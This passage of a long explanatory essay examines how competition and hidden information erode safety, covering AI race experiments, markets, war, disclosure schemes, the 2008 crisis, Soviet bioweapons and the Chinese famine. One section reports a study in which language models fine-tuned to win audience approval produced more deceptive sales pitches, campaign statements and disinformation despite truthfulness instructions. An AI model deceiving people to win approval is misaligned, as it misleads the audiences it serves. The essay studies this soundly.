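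When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to copy their rival. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

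The evidence on race position, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that being further ahead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice.

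These findings are exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm them. They also can't show that a rival's move caused a player's next one, because both players had been reacting to each other since the first round. More importantly, the researchers never varied competition. Every participant had one rival and the same prize. Without a group that worked alone or shared the prize, the results can't show how much the race reduced safety. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment left out the shared danger that accounts for much of the recklessness in Gan's model.

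### Language models tuned to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for approval using two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model played twenty people with different life stories, each of whom explained what they thought of the two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the first model to write more like the winner. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained model then competed with its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and a stronger model checked the messages for deception.

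The next table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
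| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from at least 78 to 80. The paper's summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. For sales and elections, the summary pairs a gain from one model or training method with an increase in deception from another, so it doesn't show how much deception accompanied the gain in any single model.

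Some of the results are better supported than others. When human judges compared Llama's product descriptions, they chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), which is close to the simulated result. The researchers also repeated the training with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%, and populist language in campaign statements by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

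Like the race experiment, this one had no condition without competition. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and the conditions differed in how strongly the model was trained to please an audience. A monopolist seeking more sales could train a model the same way. The experiment therefore supports Alexander's claim that people who pursue one measure of success can lose other things they value, but it can't show that rivals make the loss worse.

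### How large the effect is

The best measurement of racing in real work comes from biology. Scientists who work out the structures of proteins deposit them in a public database, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared promising structures (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (at the 10th). Scientists were 60% more likely to be racing another team on the promising structures. They finished these over two months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical promising structure would be worse than roughly three quarters of the unpromising ones.

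The drop in quality was smaller among publicly funded groups whose job was to cover a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that competition lowered quality, and not just that promising proteins are harder to work with. Hill and Stein also randomly varied how much competition researchers expected in a survey experiment, and those who expected more worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is much stronger evidence that competition itself reduces care than either AI experiment provides.

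Other teams later repeated much of the biologists' work and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Such repairs might not be possible after a catastrophe.

Measured effects of this kind are moderate, while in some of the models racing adds 40 or even 70 percentage points of risk. Both can be right, because a moderate loss of care can have a large effect when safety depends on several precautions. In the earlier example, each of three barriers fails 10% of the time. If racing raised each failure rate to 15% and the failures remained independent, all three would fail together 0.34% of the time instead of 0.1%, more than tripling the risk of disaster. That risk would still be far below the models' highest figures, which require either a technology that is very dangerous to begin with or rivals who give up nearly all their precautions.

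The evidence that racing reduces safety is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of the effect. Racing can reasonably be expected to multiply the risk several times where precautions have to work together. But tripling the risk matters little if it starts at one in a million and a great deal if it starts at 10%, and none of these studies measured the starting risk for AI.

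The value of a head start is another large unknown, and it may be easier to measure. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 81% if a head start is worth twice as much as assumed and 49% if it is worth half as much. AI companies could help narrow this range, because they can see how many customers they lose when a rival releases a stronger model first. If head starts are worth a lot, a policy that halved their value would reduce the risk in that scenario almost as much as a common rule that delayed everyone by a year.

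## When hidden information causes harm, and when disclosure does

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, teams usually took more risk when they knew more about each other's capabilities. The five chemical firms had the opposite problem, because their customers would have paid for a night watch but couldn't see whether a firm had one. Whether secrecy or openness does more harm depends on what the information is about and who receives it.

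### Why good cars stay off the market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of harm from hidden information. Akerlof imagines used cars whose quality lies anywhere between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But only the owners know how good their cars are, so buyers judge each car by the average quality of those on offer.

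- At a price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than p to them, so the quality on offer runs from 0 to p.
- The average quality is therefore p/2.
- A buyer values such a car at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price.

At a price of 1, the cars on offer are worth 0.75 to buyers on average. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the rest are worth only about 0.56 on average. At every price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody sells a car. On average, a car would have been worth 0.5 more to a buyer than to its owner.

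The market collapses because owners know more than buyers. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would all value their cars at the average of 1, buyers would pay up to 1.5, and every car could find a buyer. But when an owner knows the car's quality, their willingness to sell suggests the car is worth less. Akerlof uses the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. A higher premium drives away the healthier applicants, which leaves the insurer with customers who cost even more.

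Guarantees, brand names and professional licences can all help. So can a minimum standard, even if buyers learn nothing else. Suppose an inspector bars every car with a quality below 1. At a price of 2, all the remaining owners are willing to sell, and their cars are worth 2.25 to buyers on average. The worse half of the cars stays off the market, but trade in the better half recovers 75% of the lost value.

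Hidden safety works a little differently, because people may keep buying a product that nobody makes safely. Suppose a chemical costs 10 to make carelessly and 12 to make carefully. Buyers value it at 10 if it is made carelessly and 13 if it is made carefully, but can't tell which plants are careful. If half are, buyers pay 11.5. Careless plants earn 1.5 and careful ones lose 0.5, so careful plants close or drop their precautions until the price falls to 10. That still covers the cost of careless production, so trade continues. Better information would bring back the precautions that buyers will pay for, but it might not protect a neighbouring town that buys no chemicals.

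### Care that nobody can check

The chemical market would be stable if careful plants had to stay careful. With 80% of plants careful, the price is 12.4 and a careful plant makes a profit. But any plant that secretly drops its precautions saves 2, and its customers keep paying the same price. This problem, called hidden action, can destroy a market that would have survived hidden quality.

Insurance makes people less careful in a similar way. Suppose a warehouse has a 5% chance each year of a fire that costs its owner 100, and precautions that cost 2 would cut the chance to 1%. An uninsured owner takes them, because they reduce the expected loss from 5 to 1. A fully insured owner saves nothing by taking them, so skips them unless the insurer can check. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer expects it and has to charge at least 5. If the insurer could see the precautions, it could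 charge 1, and the owner would pay 3 in total, including the precautions. Both sides would welcome that deal, but the owner can't prove that the precautions were taken.

Insurers can respond by covering only part of the loss. In this example, owners take precautions if they bear more than half the cost of a fire, but this leaves them badly protected when one happens. Externalities weaken the incentive to take care, as insurance does. A laboratory that would bear a hundredth of the damage from an escaped virus has as little reason to be careful as an owner with 99% cover.

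An article in the magazine *Choices* compares restaurant hygiene scores from the years before restaurants had to show them to customers. Chain restaurants were cleaner on average than independent ones, presumably because a dirty branch harms the whole chain's reputation. But franchised branches tended to be dirtier than those the chain owned. A franchisee who spends less on cleaning keeps the savings but shares the damage to the chain's reputation with every other branch.

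### Two states that would both prefer a settlement

Hidden information can also turn a dispute into a war. Fighting is destructive, so two governments that agree on its likely outcome should prefer a settlement that reflects that outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them from reaching one.

In his example, two states bargain over $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, a deal is impossible if both states put their own chances of winning above 70%.

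Rational governments that disagree about their chances of winning a war must have different information. They could in principle share it, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to misstate what it knows. Suppose two states are equally likely to win, and both know that war would cost the first state $20. The first state doesn't know whether war would cost the second $5 or $45, and considers the two equally likely.

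| First state's demand | If war costs the second state $5 | If war costs the second state $45 | Average for the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | Accepts | Accepts | $55 |
| $95 | Fights (war is worth $30 to the first state) | Accepts | $62.50 |

The first state does better on average by demanding $95, even though this leads to war half the time. The second state could announce that war would cost it only $5, but it would also gain from saying this if its true cost were $45, because it would then keep $45 instead of $5. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement.

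A warning is more convincing if a bluffer would hesitate to give it. Governments can strengthen a warning by mobilising troops, for instance, or by staking their reputation at home on standing firm. But these signals also make it harder to back down, so they can lead to the war they were meant to prevent.

Fearon finds the pattern in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, and its chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. But Japan couldn't persuade the Russians, who had no reason to believe its boasts. Explaining the plan of attack might have been more convincing, but it would also have helped Russia defeat it. Ten years later, Russia told Germany that it wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary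 had already dismissed such talk as "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

War can also start when both sides know everything, if one of them can't guarantee that it will keep a deal. Suppose two states share $100 this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both sums. One state has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year. War costs each side $20, so the declining state expects $120 from fighting now. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining state $65 each year. But next year it will be too weak to fight for its share, and its rival will have no reason to pay. The rival can reliably offer at most this year's $100, which is less than $120, so the declining state attacks.

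This is a commitment problem, so the remedy is someone who can enforce the deal, and more openness would not help. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's causes to a race for superintelligent AI and treats the inability to commit as the greater danger. That seems right if the winner's advantage would be large and permanent, because rivals would then have little reason to trust a promise to share it later.

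*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular war breaks out. Fearon's account is therefore better at identifying what makes war more likely than at predicting individual wars.

### When rivals learn where they stand

If secrecy can lead to war, rivals in a race might be safer if they knew each other's strength. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that this depends on how much a small lead matters. They start from the model by Armstrong and colleagues and keep its three cases of what teams know. But they add luck, so the team with the higher score (capability minus safety) doesn't always win. Its chance of winning is

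1/(1 + exp(−dL))

where L is its lead in score and d is the "decisiveness" of the race. At d = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at very high values the slightest lead wins.

Disclosure can then make rivals more careful or less careful, depending on the gap it reveals. Rivals who learn that they are far apart take more care, because the weaker one has little chance of catching up and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing. Level rivals become more reckless when they learn that they are level, because either could win by cutting a few precautions. In the model, two exactly level rivals who know it choose a safety of 2/(de), or full safety if this is more than 1, where e again measures how much they mind losing. The table uses e = 0.9.

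| Decisiveness (d) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety chosen by level rivals | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |

These are the worst cases, and most rivals aren't exactly level. When Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged over all possible gaps for one set of assumptions, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only when d was above about 6. Below that, the calming effect of public knowledge was stronger. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's strength may cut precautions in the hope that the rival is weak too, but it has little to gain from doing so if it knows it is far behind. When no team knew any team's capability, including its own, the risk was never higher than under private knowledge, but it is hard to see how a government could bring that about.

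The historical examples given for the model are suggestive but less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. If the model were right, the race should then have slowed. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of being behind can't explain most of the build-up. South Africa fits the model better. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990. Its rivals couldn't see the programme's progress, and none raced to match it.

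Racers in the model also face moral hazard. If the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When nobody knows either side's capability, two sides that contribute equally to safety choose a level of safety 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered (again with e = 0.9, and unless full safety was the better choice anyway). In a forum summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader in such races, and warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

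### Grades in restaurant windows

Disclosure to the public is easier to study, because governments have tried it many times. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing cards with the hygiene grade from each restaurant's latest inspection, and most of its cities soon made restaurants display them in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before the change, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. The paper also reported that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

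The last of these findings would be the most important, but it doesn't hold up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards arrived, and illness was already falling steeply from its peak in 1994. Applying the original method to the other southern counties produced the same "effect", although none of them had changed its grading rules. Nearly 30 places worldwide have adopted restaurant grades since the original study, and officials or commentators cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

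In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that illness fell more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but not significantly more than in the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading might also have benefited neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that illness fell just as fast everywhere in it. The main source of the outbreak seems to have been a single large egg ranch, and reforms to egg production are a much more likely reason for the decline. Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue. Customers and restaurants probably responded to the grades, but there is no good evidence that fewer people in Los Angeles fell ill as a result.

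Results from New York City are more encouraging. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that after the city introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But the study compares one city with its surroundings, so it could have the same kind of error as the Los Angeles study.

Grades can also measure the wrong thing. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) found that Tennessee restaurants with outbreaks had the same average scores as restaurants without any. None of the 12 most commonly cited violations was a critical hazard, and individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92. A restaurant that improves such a score may not become any safer.

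In theory, a government might not need to make disclosure compulsory. Suppose owners in Akerlof's market could prove their cars' quality for free. If none of them did, buyers would assume an average quality of 1, so the owners of better cars would show proof. Buyers would then assume that the remaining cars averaged 0.5, and owners of cars above that would show proof too. This would continue until every owner had shown proof except the owner of the worst car, who would gain nothing from it.

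In practice, businesses don't always disclose good results. When Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to have their grades posted online, only 58% of inspections led to a posting, according to Bederson, Jin and colleagues in *Incomplete Disclosure*. The best A restaurants were less likely to disclose than the weaker A restaurants, perhaps because they felt they could rely on their reputation. Customers therefore couldn't assume that a restaurant without a posted grade was dirty.

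### Surgeons who avoid sick patients

Disclosure can cause harm if people can improve their results without doing better work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients for each hospital and surgeon. Both states adjusted the figures for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that no database records.

Publishing surgeons' death rates can lead to more deaths if surgeons respond by turning away very ill patients. In an invented example, a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 very ill patients with a 10% risk of dying with surgery and a 20% risk without it. If the surgeon operates on all 100, an average of 2.8 die, and the published death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the very ill, the published rate falls to 1%, but an average of 4.8 of the 100 patients die.

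Earlier studies, which looked only at patients who had the operation, found dramatic improvements. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) instead followed elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can't choose who belongs to this group. The paper compared trends in the two states with trends in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994.

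After the report cards appeared, heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have bypass surgery, but the whole increase was among less ill patients, those who hadn't been in hospital during the previous year. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. The sicker patients' death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and showed no significant change in another. Costs rose for both groups. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

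The cards also did some good, because more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them. The study ends too soon after publication of the cards began to capture slower improvements in surgery, so its overall conclusion that they left patients worse off applies only to the short run.

Keeping surgeons' report cards confidential might reduce the temptation to turn patients away, but it could remove the reason to improve. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), only public report cards seem to affect quality and the choice of patients.

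Disclosure worked differently for surgeons and restaurants partly because surgeons could improve their figures by choosing whom to treat. A restaurant can't raise its hygiene grade by turning away customers who get sick easily, because inspectors grade the kitchen. Inspecting conduct avoids this problem if inspectors check the conduct that matters, which the Tennessee scores apparently didn't measure.

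### Who should learn what

The case for disclosure is strongest for companies' safety practices. In a stag hunt, where each firm prefers to take precautions if its rivals do, proof that rivals are taking them can be enough for cautious firms to do the same. It also lets customers reward careful firms. An outside inspector should provide this proof because companies have an incentive to exaggerate their precautions, just as Fearon argued that states have an incentive to misrepresent their military strength. The inspector also needs to be independent of the companies it inspects. Credit-rating agencies are a well-known warning, since their customers are the firms they rate.

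Publishing accident counts is a poor choice because a laboratory can lower its count by reporting fewer accidents. It would be safer to publish whether an inspector found the required precautions in place and let laboratories report near-misses confidentially. Even accurate reports of unsafe conduct can encourage more of it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players whose rival had just made an unsafe choice were more likely to make one themselves. Inspectors therefore need the power to correct unsafe conduct as well as expose it.

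Whether to disclose capabilities is a harder question. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, it is better to tell everybody where they stand early in a race, when luck matters much more than a small lead. Near the finish, it is better if close rivals don't know. But a rival who has fallen far behind in this model can only choose how carefully to race, while in Fearon's account a state that foresees its own decline can also attack. News of a widening gap might therefore make two companies more careful, but between two nuclear powers it might provoke an attack.

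A regulator has more reason than rivals to know a system's capabilities, because it can't decide which precautions to require without knowing how dangerous the system is. It can also keep the information from competitors. Hidden capabilities would also make any agreement on the pace of development hard to check, so secrecy that keeps rivals from taking reckless risks to finish first may also keep them from slowing down together.

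Dangerous methods need the most protection, because nobody can take them back once they are published. Physicists in several countries published important results on nuclear fission until around 1940, when American scientists began to withhold theirs. Even so, Soviet spies probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, according to work by Ord that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. Gan's model supports publishing AI research, because a company can't gain a lead from methods that all its rivals have. That reasoning is sound only if nobody except the rivals can use the methods. Published instructions for making a pathogen more infectious would also reach people who aren't in any race, so the instructions should stay secret even if secrecy gives one laboratory an advantage. Laboratories should share methods for making a technology safer, unless those methods also reveal how to make it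 more dangerous.

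## Four disasters traced to their causes

Real disasters usually mix several processes, whereas a model can isolate one. A banking crisis, a weapons accident, a famine and the collapse of a fishery look very different, so they are a rough test of Schmachtenberger's claim that all man-made catastrophes share a few causes.

### The financial crisis of 2008

American house prices began to fall in 2006 after a long boom. As borrowers stopped paying their mortgages, banks around the world lost hundreds of billions of dollars on securities that depended on those payments. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the US government rescued the insurer AIG. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis. When it reported in January 2011, more than 26 million Americans had no job, couldn't find full-time work or had given up looking. About 4 million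 families had lost their homes, and households had lost $11 trillion, according to GW Today's *A Fiscal Failure* (2011).

The securities were hard to judge. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the payments in layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche were paid first, so they lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) was built the same way from tranches of other securities. Many buyers never examined the underlying loans and relied on grades (AAA is the highest) from the rating agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The companies that issue securities pay for these grades and prefer high ones to accurate ones.

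The right grade for a top tranche depends heavily on whether borrowers default together. As with the three safety barriers, a shared cause, here a housing slump, can make loans fail together far more often than their separate records suggest. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) argue in *Credit Rating Crisis* that one of the main causes of the ratings' failure was reliance on models that left out such economy-wide shocks.

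Moody's gave its AAA grade to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and 83% of them were later downgraded, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that a US Senate panel thought the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 were perhaps the immediate trigger of the financial crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies, although four of its ten members dissented from its report.

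#### A third rating agency

Many politicians and investors expected more competition between agencies to improve ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this on American corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P had long dominated that market, but Fitch grew quickly after a merger in 1997. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth that year to about a third in 2007. Fitch's share grew at different speeds in different industries, so Becker and Milbourn could compare those industries.

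Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a rating one step higher for about one firm in five, or one in nine when each firm was compared with itself over time. The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In industries where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P considered speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe ("investment grade"), but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

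Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a rating agency protects its reputation only while enough future profit depends on it. Suppose inflating a rating brings in an extra 2 but carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the agency all its future profits. If those profits are worth 30, the expected loss is 3, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new rival cuts them to 15, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and inflating the rating becomes profitable.

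Ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which is evidence that defaults there weren't already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn also found that the bonds Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, so its choice of bonds doesn't explain the rise.

The finding on higher ratings is still disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research in which ratings of insurance companies improved after S&P began to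 compete with the established agency there. More competition doesn't guarantee better ratings, but it may not always make them worse.

Becker and Milbourn's study also leaves out the securities at the centre of the crisis, because Fitch had been rating those from early on and there was no similar change to study. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) looks at CDOs. Investors paid more for AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P, yet these defaulted more often than tranches rated by only one of them. Griffin and colleagues could compare the two agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. Estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and estimates of how far defaults would coincide differed by 57%, but the agencies nearly always agreed on the rating.

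They seem to have reached this agreement by adjusting towards the more lenient agency. When Moody's model allowed 10% more of a CDO to be AAA than S&P's did, S&P went about 7% above its own model's result. Moody's moved by about 3.5% in the opposite case. If these adjustments had reflected real knowledge about the assets, CDOs with larger ones should have held up well, but they suffered more downgrades later. This is better evidence of competition weakening a safeguard than the corporate bond study, because it catches each agency responding to its rival on the same deal. (Benmelech and Dlugosz had found more downgrades among securities with a single rating, but their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.)

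#### Lenders who carried on

Mortgage lenders also saw some of the danger. By September 2004, executives at Countrywide, one of the largest, recognised that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", according to the Commission. Less than a year later they wrote that some loans could be financially catastrophic for the firm itself, but they kept making them. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the *Financial Times* that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance. He was talking about loans for company takeovers, but many people have since applied the remark to the whole boom.

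A lender that stopped alone would have lost customers to its rivals, and house prices would probably have fallen anyway. In an early version of *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) found signs of this pressure in more than 50 million American mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006. When new lenders entered a local market, the established ones turned down fewer applicants, even after allowing for rising house prices and the sale of loans to investors. The published version (2012) put more weight on fast-growing demand for credit. Neither version can show why lenders cut their standards, because a lender that did so expecting prices to rise would look the same in the data as one that was afraid to stop first.

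#### Insiders who lost money too

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, think such expectations explain the crisis much better than hidden information does. They point out that issuers gave investors a great deal of data on mortgage securities. Investors correctly estimated from it how much they would lose if house prices fell, but they didn't expect prices to fall. Rising loan payments don't explain most foreclosures either. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84% had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan.

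Their best argument is about who lost money. In Akerlof's market, the informed seller sells the bad car, but the banks that created these securities kept so many that their own losses nearly brought down the financial system. Some of the biggest winners were investors with little previous experience of mortgages.

This is strong evidence against a simple story of deception, but a bank's executives can also lack information about its own holdings. Citigroup had $40 billion in AAA-rated mortgage securities, and its chief executive told the Commission that a holding like that would never have drawn his attention. Nobody at the top looked further because of the rating. Foote and colleagues also accept that AAA tranches of CDOs did much worse than AAA tranches of ordinary mortgage securities, although the same banks built both from the same kind of loans. Optimism about house prices doesn't explain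 that difference by itself.

More honest ratings would therefore probably have made the crisis smaller, mainly by shrinking the market for CDOs, but they might not have prevented it. A common rule on lending or borrowing would have helped under either explanation. By one measure, some large investment banks held $40 of assets for every $1 of their own capital, so a 2.5% fall in the value of those assets could wipe out that capital. The US Federal Reserve had the power to set mortgage standards for every lender at once but didn't use it. None of this explains why so many people expected prices to keep rising, and Foote and colleagues say economists have no reliable theory of such bubbles.

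### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans all offensive work with any biological agent, but it did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

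The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox in the wild. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

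An accident had given them a clue ten years earlier. In the spring of 1979, workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk took a clogged filter out of an exhaust vent and didn't replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over a ceramics factory and a nearby town, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet reports give 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The government blamed contaminated meat, but in 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

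Soviet scientists had reason to think they were only keeping up with the United States. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a lie. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret American programme continued.

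Suspicion can keep a programme going even when nobody wants to attack. Suppose a government loses 10 units by running a programme and 50 by being without one when its rival has one. If it only wants to be safe, it will keep its programme when it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is cheating. If inspections lower its estimate from 50% to 10%, it will stop. This is a stag hunt, like the five firms' case, and a trustworthy report on the other side is again enough to solve it.

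Biological work is harder to inspect than a night watch, though, because vaccines and weapons need much of the same equipment and skill. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes a live anthrax vaccine that Soviet researchers developed and tested on more than 2 million farm animals. They later made the vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients both together. The same technique could make a weapon strain resistant. In Iraq, UN inspectors had far greater powers than any treaty had given them, but it still took them from 1991 to 1995 to make the government admit it had produced biological weapons.

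Inspections might therefore have slowed the Soviet programme or kept it smaller, but it's doubtful that they would have ended it. The stag hunt explains only part of the Soviet decision to continue, because the United States was under the same treaty, with the same lack of inspectors, and it stopped. The United States had nuclear weapons, its officers saw little military use for germs, and its officials worried about developing a cheap weapon that small states could copy. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it built a far larger germ weapons programme than it would have needed to match a hidden rival. This suggests that it wanted an advantage or that the institutes had gained enough influence to keep themselves growing.

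Rivalry and secrecy explain why there was a weapons plant next to a town, but the accident itself happened because someone left out a filter, a mistake people also make in peaceful factories. Secrecy then made the damage worse, because local doctors had to treat patients without knowing what the plant had released.

### The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961

Neither a market nor a rival state caused the deadliest of the four disasters. Estimates of its death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million, with many close to 30 million.

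In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The government merged family farms into huge communes, and local officials competed to report the best harvest. One commune in Hubei province claimed to have grown more than 36,000 jin of rice on a single mu, or about 270 tonnes per hectare, roughly a hundred times a normal yield. At the end of the year the government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but its statisticians later put the true figure at 200 million.

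The government took its share of the grain on the basis of these reports. Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes and needs 70 to eat, and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. An honest report leaves the village exactly enough. If its leader reports 150 tonnes, the state takes 45, and the village is left with 55, about a fifth less than it needs. If the leader reports 200, only 40 are left. But a leader who reports 100 when the neighbours report 150 looks incompetent or disloyal. Although the leaders all work for the same employer, they are in a race with an externality, because each has a reason to report a little more than the others and the villagers go short of food as a result.

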